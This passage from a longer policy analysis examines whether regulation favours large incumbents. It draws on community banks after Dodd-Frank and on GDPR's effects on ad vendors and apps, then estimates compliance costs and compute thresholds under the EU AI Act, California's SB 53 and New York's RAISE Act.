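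Evidence on small banks' profits is mixed. Siems cites a 2016 study by Cyree, which found that small banks' profits fell and their staff numbers rose after the Dodd-Frank Act. GAO judged that regulation had a modest effect on community banks' profits. Jones and colleagues found that community banks' running costs fell relative to their assets after the recession, then rose but stayed below earlier levels. Banks may have saved money elsewhere while spending more on compliance, so the lower running costs do not show that the new rules were cheap.

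Siems and Ross call regulation a significant contributor to the decline of community banks but acknowledge that their data show correlation, not causation. The decline began long before the Dodd-Frank Act. In rural areas, the smallest banks' share of deposits fell markedly in the 1980s and 1990s but changed little between 2001 and 2012, according to a study listed in the St. Louis Fed's *Banking Research and Analysis*. That study ended before some of the Act's main rules took effect, so it cannot rule out later damage.

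### Did the largest banks gain?

The surveys of community banks cannot answer this question because they leave out the largest banks. Alvero and colleagues used a model that includes those banks to simulate the industry with and without the duties that begin at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets.

| Simulated effect of the duties | Banks under $10 billion | Banks with $10 billion to $50 billion | Banks over $50 billion |
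|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit | +0.07% | −0.40% | −1.27% |
| Share of all bank assets, relative to its previous level | −0.06% | −0.22% | +0.02% |

The largest banks' market share rose very slightly, even though their profits fell the most. Some medium-sized banks shrank to avoid the duties, and fewer small banks opened because a new bank was less valuable if it might face the duties later.

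The simulation may exaggerate the largest banks' losses, though. It treats the duties as a tax that takes the same percentage of profit from every bank above a threshold, so a bank with $2 trillion in assets pays about 40 times as much as one with $50 billion. If part of the cost is fixed, such as the work of writing a plan for winding up the bank, the largest banks would lose a smaller share of their profit. Bunching cannot be used to check this, because it gives cost estimates only for banks close to a threshold.

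The simulated effects are also far too small to explain the decline in community banks. In the model, the duties reduced the total number of banks by only 0.18 percent, while the number of community banks actually fell by about 24 percent. Rules that apply to banks of every size may have done more harm to small banks, but the simulation leaves them out.

The largest banks would have gained little if those rules had driven small banks out of business. In Alvero and colleagues' sample, banks with more than $50 billion in assets already held 89 percent of assets in 2010, while banks with $1 billion to $10 billion held 6 percent. Most community banks that disappeared were bought by other community banks, so their customers tended to move to a somewhat larger local bank instead of a national one.

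## Did European privacy law favour large technology firms?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, from Google to a one-person app developer. Unlike some banking rules, which get stricter as a bank grows, it makes few distinctions by size. Within a week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites had dropped many of their outside technology suppliers but mostly kept Google. Google still lost customers, and the best evidence on profits is that technology firms exposed to the law earned less.

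### What the law requires

The EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. Under the law, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. Personal data includes IP addresses and the identifiers in cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser. People can ask to see, correct, delete or transfer their data. Companies must audit how they handle data, protect it and report breaches, and some must appoint a data protection officer. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

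Many of these duties impose largely fixed costs. A firm needs legal advice, a privacy policy and a way of answering requests whether it has 10,000 users or 10 million. Other costs grow with the amount of data. The research review *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 2024 study by Demirer and others found that EU firms cut their data storage by 26 percent relative to American firms, as if data had become 22 percent more expensive.

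### Websites dropped vendors but kept Google

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors often receive data about the visitors. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between late May and early December 2018, using a connection that made each scan look like a visit from France. One week after the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by about 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. The number of advertising vendors fell by 24 percent.

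The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares. Four vendors with 25 percent each score 2,500. If one grows to 40 percent and the others shrink to 20 percent each, the score rises to 2,800. A vendor's market share here means its share of all connections between websites and vendors, not of revenue.

The last column of the table shows how often sites that had used both the leading vendor and a competitor kept the leader when they dropped one of the two.

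| Type of vendor | Change in concentration after one week | Change by the end of 2018 | Sites that kept the leader after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% | – |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% | 98.9% (Google) |
| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% | 74.3% (Google) |
| Audience measurement | +5.8% | −0.2% | 93.5% (Google) |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% | 87.2% (Facebook) |

Google's share of all connections rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent in the first week. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen by 6 percent.

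However, both companies gained share in a shrinking market. Google's main advertising platform fell from 62.8 to 57.2 percent of sites, and Facebook fell from 49.8 to 45.0 percent. Each lost 9 or 10 percent of its sites, while vendors as a whole lost about 15 percent of their connections.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to about their original levels, although advertising remained more concentrated. Some of the recovery would probably have happened anyway, because websites had been adding vendors for years. Websites may also have stopped worrying about the law, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020.

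Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group of websites unaffected by the law, so they looked at two later events that made enforcement seem more likely: a new version of the advertising industry's consent system in autumn 2020 and a French regulator's deadline in spring 2021. Both times, vendor use fell and concentration rose. The repeated pattern makes it unlikely that the 2018 result was a coincidence, and suggests that the effect might have lasted longer if regulators had enforced the law from the start.

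Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and found a much smaller increase in concentration, of 1.7 percent. Google's market share rose by 0.3 percentage points. Their data came from servers in California, so they recorded what a site loaded for an American visitor. Many sites had no legal duty to change anything for such visitors, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Both studies found that concentration rose and that Google accounted for the rise. When Peukert and colleagues excluded Google, they found no clear change in concentration.

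The law seems to have had a modest effect on the industry's structure in the longer run. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, concluded that the law left this structure largely unchanged, although it may have made online advertising more concentrated.

### Did the law drive apps out of the market?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent after the law took effect. The paper attributes both declines to the GDPR.

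The claim about existing apps is weak. In a response to the study, Kollnig and Binns (University of Oxford, 2022) pointed out that Google was clearing out its store at the time. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed those that did not. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day in late March 2018, and about half a million more were gone by the end of April, weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable drop in 2018.

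Janßen and colleagues found that apps requesting sensitive data, such as a user's location, were about twice as likely to leave in the first quarter (30 percent against 16 percent). But Google had also been removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. The developer's location made little difference. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 percent in six distant countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues took this as a sign that the law's effects reached far beyond the EU, but a worldwide removal of apps by Google would produce the same pattern.

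The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because it was also about half in Apple's store. Google's clean-up cannot explain that, although a general slowdown in the app business could. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The law therefore probably kept some apps off the market, but the survey is not evidence that it caused the whole fall.

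It is also unclear whether large developers benefited. The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3 percent of total usage, so the remaining apps could not have gained much from their users. Existing apps had to comply with the law too, so they lacked the protection that grandfathering gives an old factory. Janßen and colleagues did not compare large developers with small ones. In the main version of their economic model, competition keeps developers' profits at zero with or without the law, and in the other version total profits fall by 58 percent.

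### Why large vendors kept more of their customers

Large vendors could have had an advantage for at least three reasons: they can spread fixed compliance costs over more customers, customers may see them as legally safer, and they have more user data of their own. Johnson and Shriver divide the reasons similarly in their slides *Data minimization & concentration*, but they list consent instead of user data.

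Fixed costs probably explain little of small vendors' loss of customers in the first week. If they had been the main cause, small vendors should have closed or raised their prices. Johnson and colleagues could not observe prices, but they found that very few vendors disappeared. The largest one to disappear from mainly European websites had been on only 101 of them. Fixed costs could still matter over several years, by weakening small vendors or discouraging new ones.

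The legal explanation is that liability leads websites to prefer large vendors. Peukert and colleagues explain that a website can be jointly responsible when a vendor misuses its visitors' data. Suppose a small vendor charges $4,000 a year and a large one charges $5,000. If the website thinks that using the small vendor adds a 1 percent chance each year of a $200,000 fine, the small vendor's expected cost rises to $6,000 a year, and the large vendor is cheaper. The small vendor loses the sale even if it obeys the law just as carefully and spends no more per customer on doing so, because the website cannot easily check its compliance.

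Some evidence suggests that legal risk made websites cut vendors. Sites with a few European visitors cut more vendors than sites with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues proposed that this was because fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a mainly American site risked as large a fine as a European one for far fewer European visitors. But this does not show why websites kept Google. A site that wants fewer advertising vendors will tend to keep the one that earns it the most money, even if all carry the same legal risk.

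Google and Facebook also collect data directly from their own users. Google can ask a person once for consent covering many services and combine the data without passing it to another company. A small advertising firm usually depends on websites to share data with it, and the GDPR made that sharing riskier. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview, predicted that companies with direct consumer relationships would have an advantage over outside advertising firms.

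Visitors' answers to consent requests do not seem to have caused the rise in concentration, which was about 25 points on websites both with and without a standard consent tool. Concentration rose more among vendors likely to use personal data (19 percent) than among the others (6 percent). Peukert and colleagues similarly found that Google gained share in advertising and visitor statistics but lost some in video players and website content delivery.

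This pattern fits both remaining explanations, because legal risk is greatest and a vendor's own data is most useful where personal data is involved. Neither study could separate the two by comparing equally trusted vendors with different amounts of data, or vendors with similar amounts of data but different levels of trust. They also could not test whether lighter duties for small vendors would have helped, because the GDPR rarely varies duties by firm size. If customers were avoiding small vendors out of legal caution, an exemption might have made the problem worse by giving customers less assurance that those vendors handled data properly.

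### Did large technology firms earn more?

A vendor's share of connections is a poor guide to its profits. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) examined profits directly. It used accounts from about 277,000 firms with patents in 31 countries outside the EU, and compared industries that sold more to European consumers with those that sold less. Among technology firms, greater exposure to the law reduced profits by 2.1 percent but had no detectable effect on sales. One-off expenses rose, but ordinary operating expenses did not. The effect on profits was no longer detectable from 2019, as one would expect if most of the cost was for setting up new systems. However, the data for 2019 were thinner, and there were almost none for 2020.

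Some technology firms may have passed part of the cost on to their customers. Profits also fell at firms in industries that bought more technology from the EU, which Frey and Presidente took as a sign that the law had made those products more expensive. Higher prices would have reduced EU suppliers' losses, but the study did not measure prices, so it cannot show whether any supplier gained overall.

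The results by firm size depend on how one measures size:

- By sales, the law affected large and small firms about equally.
- By number of employees, small firms' losses were roughly 2 percentage points greater.
- By assets, small firms lost profits and large firms had no detectable loss.

Frey and Presidente concluded that smaller firms bore the main burden, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* repeats this without mentioning the mixed results. Frey and Presidente acknowledge that their database under-represents small firms. They also counted a firm as large if it was larger than the national average, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about Google or Facebook.

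An earlier version of the study, from 2022, found larger effects. Citi reported that profits had fallen by 8 percent at companies targeting the EU, with no statistically significant loss for large technology companies. Tech Monitor reported estimated losses of 4.6 percent for large IT firms and about 12 percent for small ones, and quoted Frey saying the law had "benefitted bigger technology companies at the expense of smaller ones". By these estimates, large IT firms also lost profits, so they benefited only relative to small ones, if at all.

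The biggest companies could still be an exception. Johnson and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google's and Facebook's revenues grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market in 2018. But their revenues might have grown as fast without the GDPR. Complying also took work even for Facebook, which recruited about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers in response to the law, according to Frey and Presidente.

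## What do frontier AI rules require, and what does compliance cost?

The GDPR makes few distinctions by company size, but the main laws on frontier AI apply only to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The American laws place their heaviest duties only on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. On plausible assumptions, compliance costs a leading developer well under 1 percent of its spending. The same cost would be a much larger share of a well-funded challenger's spending, although in California the challenger would incur little of it until its revenue passed the threshold.

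### Who the rules cover

The laws measure computing power by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European threshold is 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the American one is ten times as high.

| | Who has duties | Threshold | Maximum penalty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Over 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
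| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for "large" ones | Over 10^26 operations; "large" means revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | None | None | Deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

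The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties are lighter for openly released models. If a model could cause harm on a large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

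California's SB 53 relies more on companies' own judgement. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law leaves developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. National Law Review explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

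A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it, and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Only these large developers face fines, which Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* puts at up to $1 million per violation.

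A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill to avoid overburdening small start-ups. By September 2025, the legislature had raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble SB 53. The original bill set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. RAISE still differs from SB 53 on incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours, whereas California and the EU's code of practice set deadlines that depend on severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules. RAISE also lacks the whistleblower protections that most of the other rules include. Illinois has since passed its own law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident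 reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The White House accord is voluntary. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026, and the companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
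- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. A company could therefore keep the first promise by signing a contract with an auditor, but the signing would be little guide to the audit's eventual cost.

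### Rules that may change soon

SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire auditors, but California is preparing for the possibility that some might have to. It recently passed SB 813, which sets up a system for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry must be fully running by January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

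In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended going further, with state standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). If legislators applied the standards literally to all AI companies, small developers would lose the exemption that now spares them most of the compliance cost.

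Federal law could also override state laws. The White House has proposed this, but Congress had not enacted it as of July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

### How well compute thresholds track capability

The thresholds assume that the most capable models take the most computing power to train, but that assumption is becoming less reliable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in training methods, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

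California's method of counting operations probably doesn't change the result. The definition quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anthropic's figure also includes these later stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification on Twitter.

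California also adds up the operations when a developer builds one model on another. If a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 5 × 10^25 to improve it, the improved model counts as 1.1 × 10^26 and crosses the threshold, although neither stage would have done so alone. The definition does not mention the computing power used to train a large model whose answers are then used to train a smaller one. The EU's law is broader here because it expressly counts the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

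Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model with more than 10^26 operations, even if most of its models are below that threshold. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's Claude models, and a commenter on backslashN's post thought the largest ones probably exceeded the threshold. If so, Anthropic is covered, and its revenue makes it a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a safety framework, but SB 53 would not require a transparency report for a new Claude model below the threshold, however capable it was.

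SB 53 would not cover a company that matched the leading models using 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it earned $10 billion a year. The law applies only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its revenue test only separates large frontier developers from other frontier developers. New York's law would probably not cover the company either, for the same reason.

The EU's law would cover this company, since its model used nine times the European threshold of 10^25 operations. To fall below that threshold, the company would have to train the model with less than a tenth of the computing power set as California's threshold. Even then, the European Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. One criterion is whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

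A lower threshold also covers much smaller companies. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run at the European threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs roughly $14 million. A run at the American threshold of 10^26 costs about $140 million. These figures exclude failed experiments, staff and data, but a start-up with modest funding could probably cross the European threshold while staying far below the American one.

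In 2025, the law firm Orrick expected more models to cross California's threshold as computing improved and investment grew (*California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*). That may still happen, but if cheaper computing takes smaller developers over the threshold while better methods keep some leading models below it, the law will cover some weaker models and miss some stronger ones. Experts advising California had warned of both problems before the law passed, according to FBM's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. They wanted regulators to consider a model's abilities and how people use it.

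A company can estimate computing power before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both considerations favour a compute threshold. A capability test would catch more of the models the law is meant to cover, but developers might not know their duties until late in development. The law could also combine the two, as the EU does.

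### Which costs are fixed

How heavily these duties weigh on small developers depends on whether the cost grows with the business. They fall into four groups:

| Type of cost | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Fixed per company | Safety framework, internal safety team, channel for employees' reports, board committee |
| Per model | Safety tests, technical documentation, transparency report, summary of training data |
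| Grows with use | Investigating incidents, supporting companies that build on the model |
| Delay | Tests and reports needed before release, government review before release |

Per-model costs are much like fixed costs, because testing a model for dangerous abilities takes about as long whether it has a hundred thousand users or a hundred million. Meat plants had a similar problem when each product needed its own hazard plan. However, a leading developer may release more models and have to test them for more dangers.

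Costs that grow with use are probably small, because the laws require reports only of serious incidents. Part of the cost of reporting is also fixed, because a developer with 72 hours to report an incident needs people who can investigate at short notice, even in a year without any serious incidents.

The cost of an external audit depends on what the auditor checks. Checking whether a company follows its safety framework may cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, but testing every new model will cost more when there are more models. The White House accord does not specify which kind of audit the six companies will buy.

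### Published estimates

The best-known official estimates come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act and its supporting study. They estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Meeting the other requirements would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an AI system worth €170,000, or about 4 percent of its value.

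These figures are of little use for estimating the cost of complying with frontier AI rules. They concern "high-risk" applications, such as software that screens job applicants, and the Commission published them before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models. The figure for a quality management system also assumes that the company doesn't already have one. A leading developer could easily afford €330,000, but testing a frontier model for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks is very different from documenting a hiring program.

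An estimate of compliance costs for frontier developers would also have to subtract what they would have spent anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 passed, and were already testing their models before release. The law may add little to their costs beyond lawyers, reports and some record-keeping. A challenger without a safety team would have to pay for most of the required work for the first time.

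The same work can also help a developer comply with several laws. A developer that has tested a model for the EU can use the results in its Californian transparency report, so adding up separate cost estimates for each law would overstate the total. The savings are smaller where the requirements differ, such as when incident reports are due on different schedules.

### A worked example

Suppose that full compliance costs $25 million a year. All the figures here are assumptions chosen to show how the cost varies with size:

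- $15 million for 30 staff at $500,000 each, including benefits
- $3 million for an external auditor
- $7 million for testing and documenting two new models at $3.5 million each

The leading developer spends $20 billion a year. The challenger spends $1 billion, earns $300 million, and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The small firm spends $20 million and has never trained a model with 10^25 operations or more. The table shows the cost of compliance as a share of each company's yearly spending.

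| | Everyone pays the full bill | Duties tiered as in California | Duties tiered as in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 0.125% | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| Challenger | 2.5% | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| Small firm | 125% | 0% | 0% |

The small firm could not comply and stay in business without tiering. Because the rules are tiered, it pays nothing for these duties, although in the EU it would still have some paperwork if it offered its own general-purpose model.

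In California, the challenger must produce only transparency and incident reports, assumed in the table to cost $500,000 a year, so compliance takes a smaller share of its spending than of the leading developer's. The EU's systemic-risk duties have no revenue threshold, so the challenger pays the full cost of compliance there, and the share of its spending is 20 times the leading developer's.

A challenger loses its advantage under California's rules when its revenue passes $500 million. Its yearly compliance cost then rises from $500,000 to $25 million, or about 5 percent of its revenue. Some banks stayed just below a size threshold to avoid extra duties, but an AI company whose revenue is doubling every year has much more to lose by limiting its growth.

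The $25 million figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At $2.5 million, even the challenger would pay only 0.25 percent of its spending. At $250 million, the leading developer would pay 1.25 percent and the challenger 25 percent, which might be enough to keep it from training frontier models at all. Whether the rules are a serious burden therefore depends much more on what they actually cost challengers than on what they cost the leading developers.

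Fines could change these calculations, but mainly in Europe. If the leading developer also earns $20 billion a year, the maximum European fine is $600 million, or 24 times its yearly compliance bill. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a developer that compared only fines with compliance costs might risk a few violations. Those violations could also affect its reputation and later legislation.

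### The cost of delay

These figures exclude the revenue a developer loses if compliance delays a model's release. SB 53 does not impose a waiting period, but a developer has to publish its transparency report by the time it releases the model. The report therefore delays the release only if it isn't ready when the rest of the work is done.

Federal review could take longer. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that the three companies have also agreed to share early versions of their models with the government. But the framework is not public. In ARI's *Coalition Letter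 re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president to release it. Until then, outsiders cannot easily judge how much delay the framework causes or whether it treats all developers alike.

Suppose that a new model would add $100 million a month to the leading developer's profit and $5 million to the challenger's. A one-month delay would then cost the leading developer $100 million, four times its yearly compliance bill, and the challenger $5 million, a fifth of its own. Both losses equal 0.5 percent of the company's yearly spending, so a delay, unlike the cost of a safety framework, does not automatically burden the smaller company more. It could still hurt the challenger more if investors were waiting to see the model before investing more.

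## Would AI safety rules favour the leading developers in the same way?

The older cases suggest that a rule is most likely to favour large firms when it adds a fixed cost that is heavy for their rivals, the rivals cannot avoid it, and prices can rise. Current AI laws meet these conditions only in part, because they exempt small developers and customers can switch to foreign or open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). The companies most at risk are challengers just large enough to lose their exemption. A licensing system would be more likely to protect the leaders, but the closest thing the United States had to one in 2026 kept new models from Anthropic and OpenAI off the open market for weeks.

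### The case that rules entrench the leaders

Much of the suspicion that AI safety rules would favour leading developers arises because some of them have asked for regulation. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

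David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

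Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir and runs a venture capital firm, made a similar complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy." Lonsdale owns a small stake in Anthropic, so his criticism is not simply a rival's complaint.

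*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a theoretical paper on the politics of responsible AI, notes that compliance costs "can paradoxically reinforce concentration" and that customers can become locked in to one developer's models. Together, these effects could make a challenger's temporary disadvantage permanent. If a rule delays a challenger's model by six months, and potential customers build their software around a leader's model in the meantime, many will not switch when the challenger's arrives.

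Leading developers could also gain from a joint slowdown without putting any rival at a disadvantage. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk all called for leading companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Buchanan and Tullock's argument about pollution limits shows why an agreement to slow down could be profitable. If every leader trains fewer models, each saves money without falling behind the others. The gain would last only if companies outside the agreement could not catch up, and it would not show that the leaders' fears about safety were insincere.

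Anthropic rejects the accusation. Its co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Kahn reports that Amodei replied more fully, saying Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors", mostly by exempting companies with low revenue or low training costs. Amodei gave a similar reason for supporting California's SB 53. "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition", he told KQED in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

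Not all of the leading developers have wanted regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes OpenAI warning that even modest compliance requirements could harm national security by slowing progress.

### Who would bear the fixed costs?

Amodei's reply is convincing for small developers, which have few or no duties under the current frontier laws. It is less convincing for a challenger that has just crossed a threshold, particularly in Europe, where low revenue does not exempt a company from the duties for models with systemic risk.

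The cost of compliance relative to training depends on the model, though defenders of the rules often add that it is small. Suppose it costs $3.5 million to test and document a model. That is 2.5 percent of a $140 million training run, roughly the price of reaching the American threshold, but 25 percent of a $14 million run at the European one. Counting staff and failed experiments would lower both shares, but the smaller developer would still have a much heavier burden.

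A leading developer, on the other hand, would need only a small gain to offset the cost of complying. If it has $20 billion in revenue and pays $25 million a year to comply, a price rise of 0.125 percent would cover the bill, provided it kept its customers. When compliance is this cheap, the leader can more easily end up better off in absolute terms, because the exit of even one competitor could be worth more to it than the rule costs.

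But a bill that small may not remove any competitors. For a challenger that spends $1 billion a year, the same $25 million would raise costs by 2.5 percent, whereas Ryan estimated that the cost of entering the cement industry rose by 22 percent. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because certification itself accounted for only a small part of that rise. Uncertainty about future rules may explain some of the rest, and investors in AI challengers also face a lot of it.

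Cement is a better comparison for AI than restaurants, which Kahn offers as a reason not to worry. Large restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety and labour rules, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the industry can lose many potential entrants and remain competitive. Regional cement markets had so few firms that one more or less could change the price.

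### Could customers turn to other models?

Large cotton mills found it hard to raise prices while foreign mills could sell similar cloth without following OSHA's rules. AI developers have the same problem. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and scale faster (Zhou 2026, *The China Clause*). Sacks similarly argued against a federal regulator on the grounds that China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules than the United States on some matters, such as labelling AI-generated content, but those are not the duties that would raise a frontier developer's costs.

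Open-weight models are harder still to regulate. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A company can then run the model on its own computers, and a later rule on the original developer would not remove that copy.

These alternatives limit prices only where customers consider them good enough. A shop that wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries can probably use an open model, and will switch to one if a leading developer charges more. A drug company may pay a great deal for a slightly better research model. Such customers have far fewer developers to choose from, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing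 System*. A rule that stopped a fourth company from joining them could keep prices higher for the hardest tasks, even if it didn't affect prices for simple ones. If prices were already falling, the leaders would still gain if the rule slowed the fall.

Governments could also limit customers' access to foreign alternatives. Textile import quotas made it easier for American mills to pass on the cost of the cotton dust standard, and a ban on Chinese models would make it easier for American AI developers to pass on the cost of safety rules. Strict domestic rules would be much better for the leading developers with such a ban than without it.

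### Existing models and existing safety practices

American pollution law protected old plants by holding new ones to stricter standards. AI laws have a similar effect when a duty applies only to new releases, because the leaders can keep selling their existing models without meeting it, while a challenger's first model must comply. But a power station can run for 40 years, while a leading AI model may lose most of its users to a successor within a year. The leaders therefore cannot rely on old models for long, and they may release new ones more often than challengers do.

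A more lasting advantage is that the leaders already do much of what the laws require. Meat plants that had hazard plans before 1996 were in the same position, and they paid less than other plants when the plans became compulsory. SB 53 strengthens this advantage by letting each developer design its own safety framework. Amodei told KQED that an earlier Californian bill had worried Anthropic because its precise tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date. That objection is reasonable, but a flexible law is also cheaper for a company that already has a framework. Challengers can reduce the gap by copying published frameworks, but they still have to hire people to carry them out.

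Compulsory audits could widen the gap. An auditor that has already examined a leader's systems can probably do so faster the next time, and if qualified auditors are scarce, they may serve their largest clients first. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* also points out that companies can capture their auditors. An auditor that earns most of its income from one leading developer has a reason to be lenient with it, and that leniency would make enforcement uneven even if the written standard were the same for everyone.

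Government testing raises the same concern, because a company whose executives know the officials may get a faster answer. The events of summer 2026 provide some evidence on this, and on how much a delay can harm the leading developers themselves.

### The release restrictions of 2026

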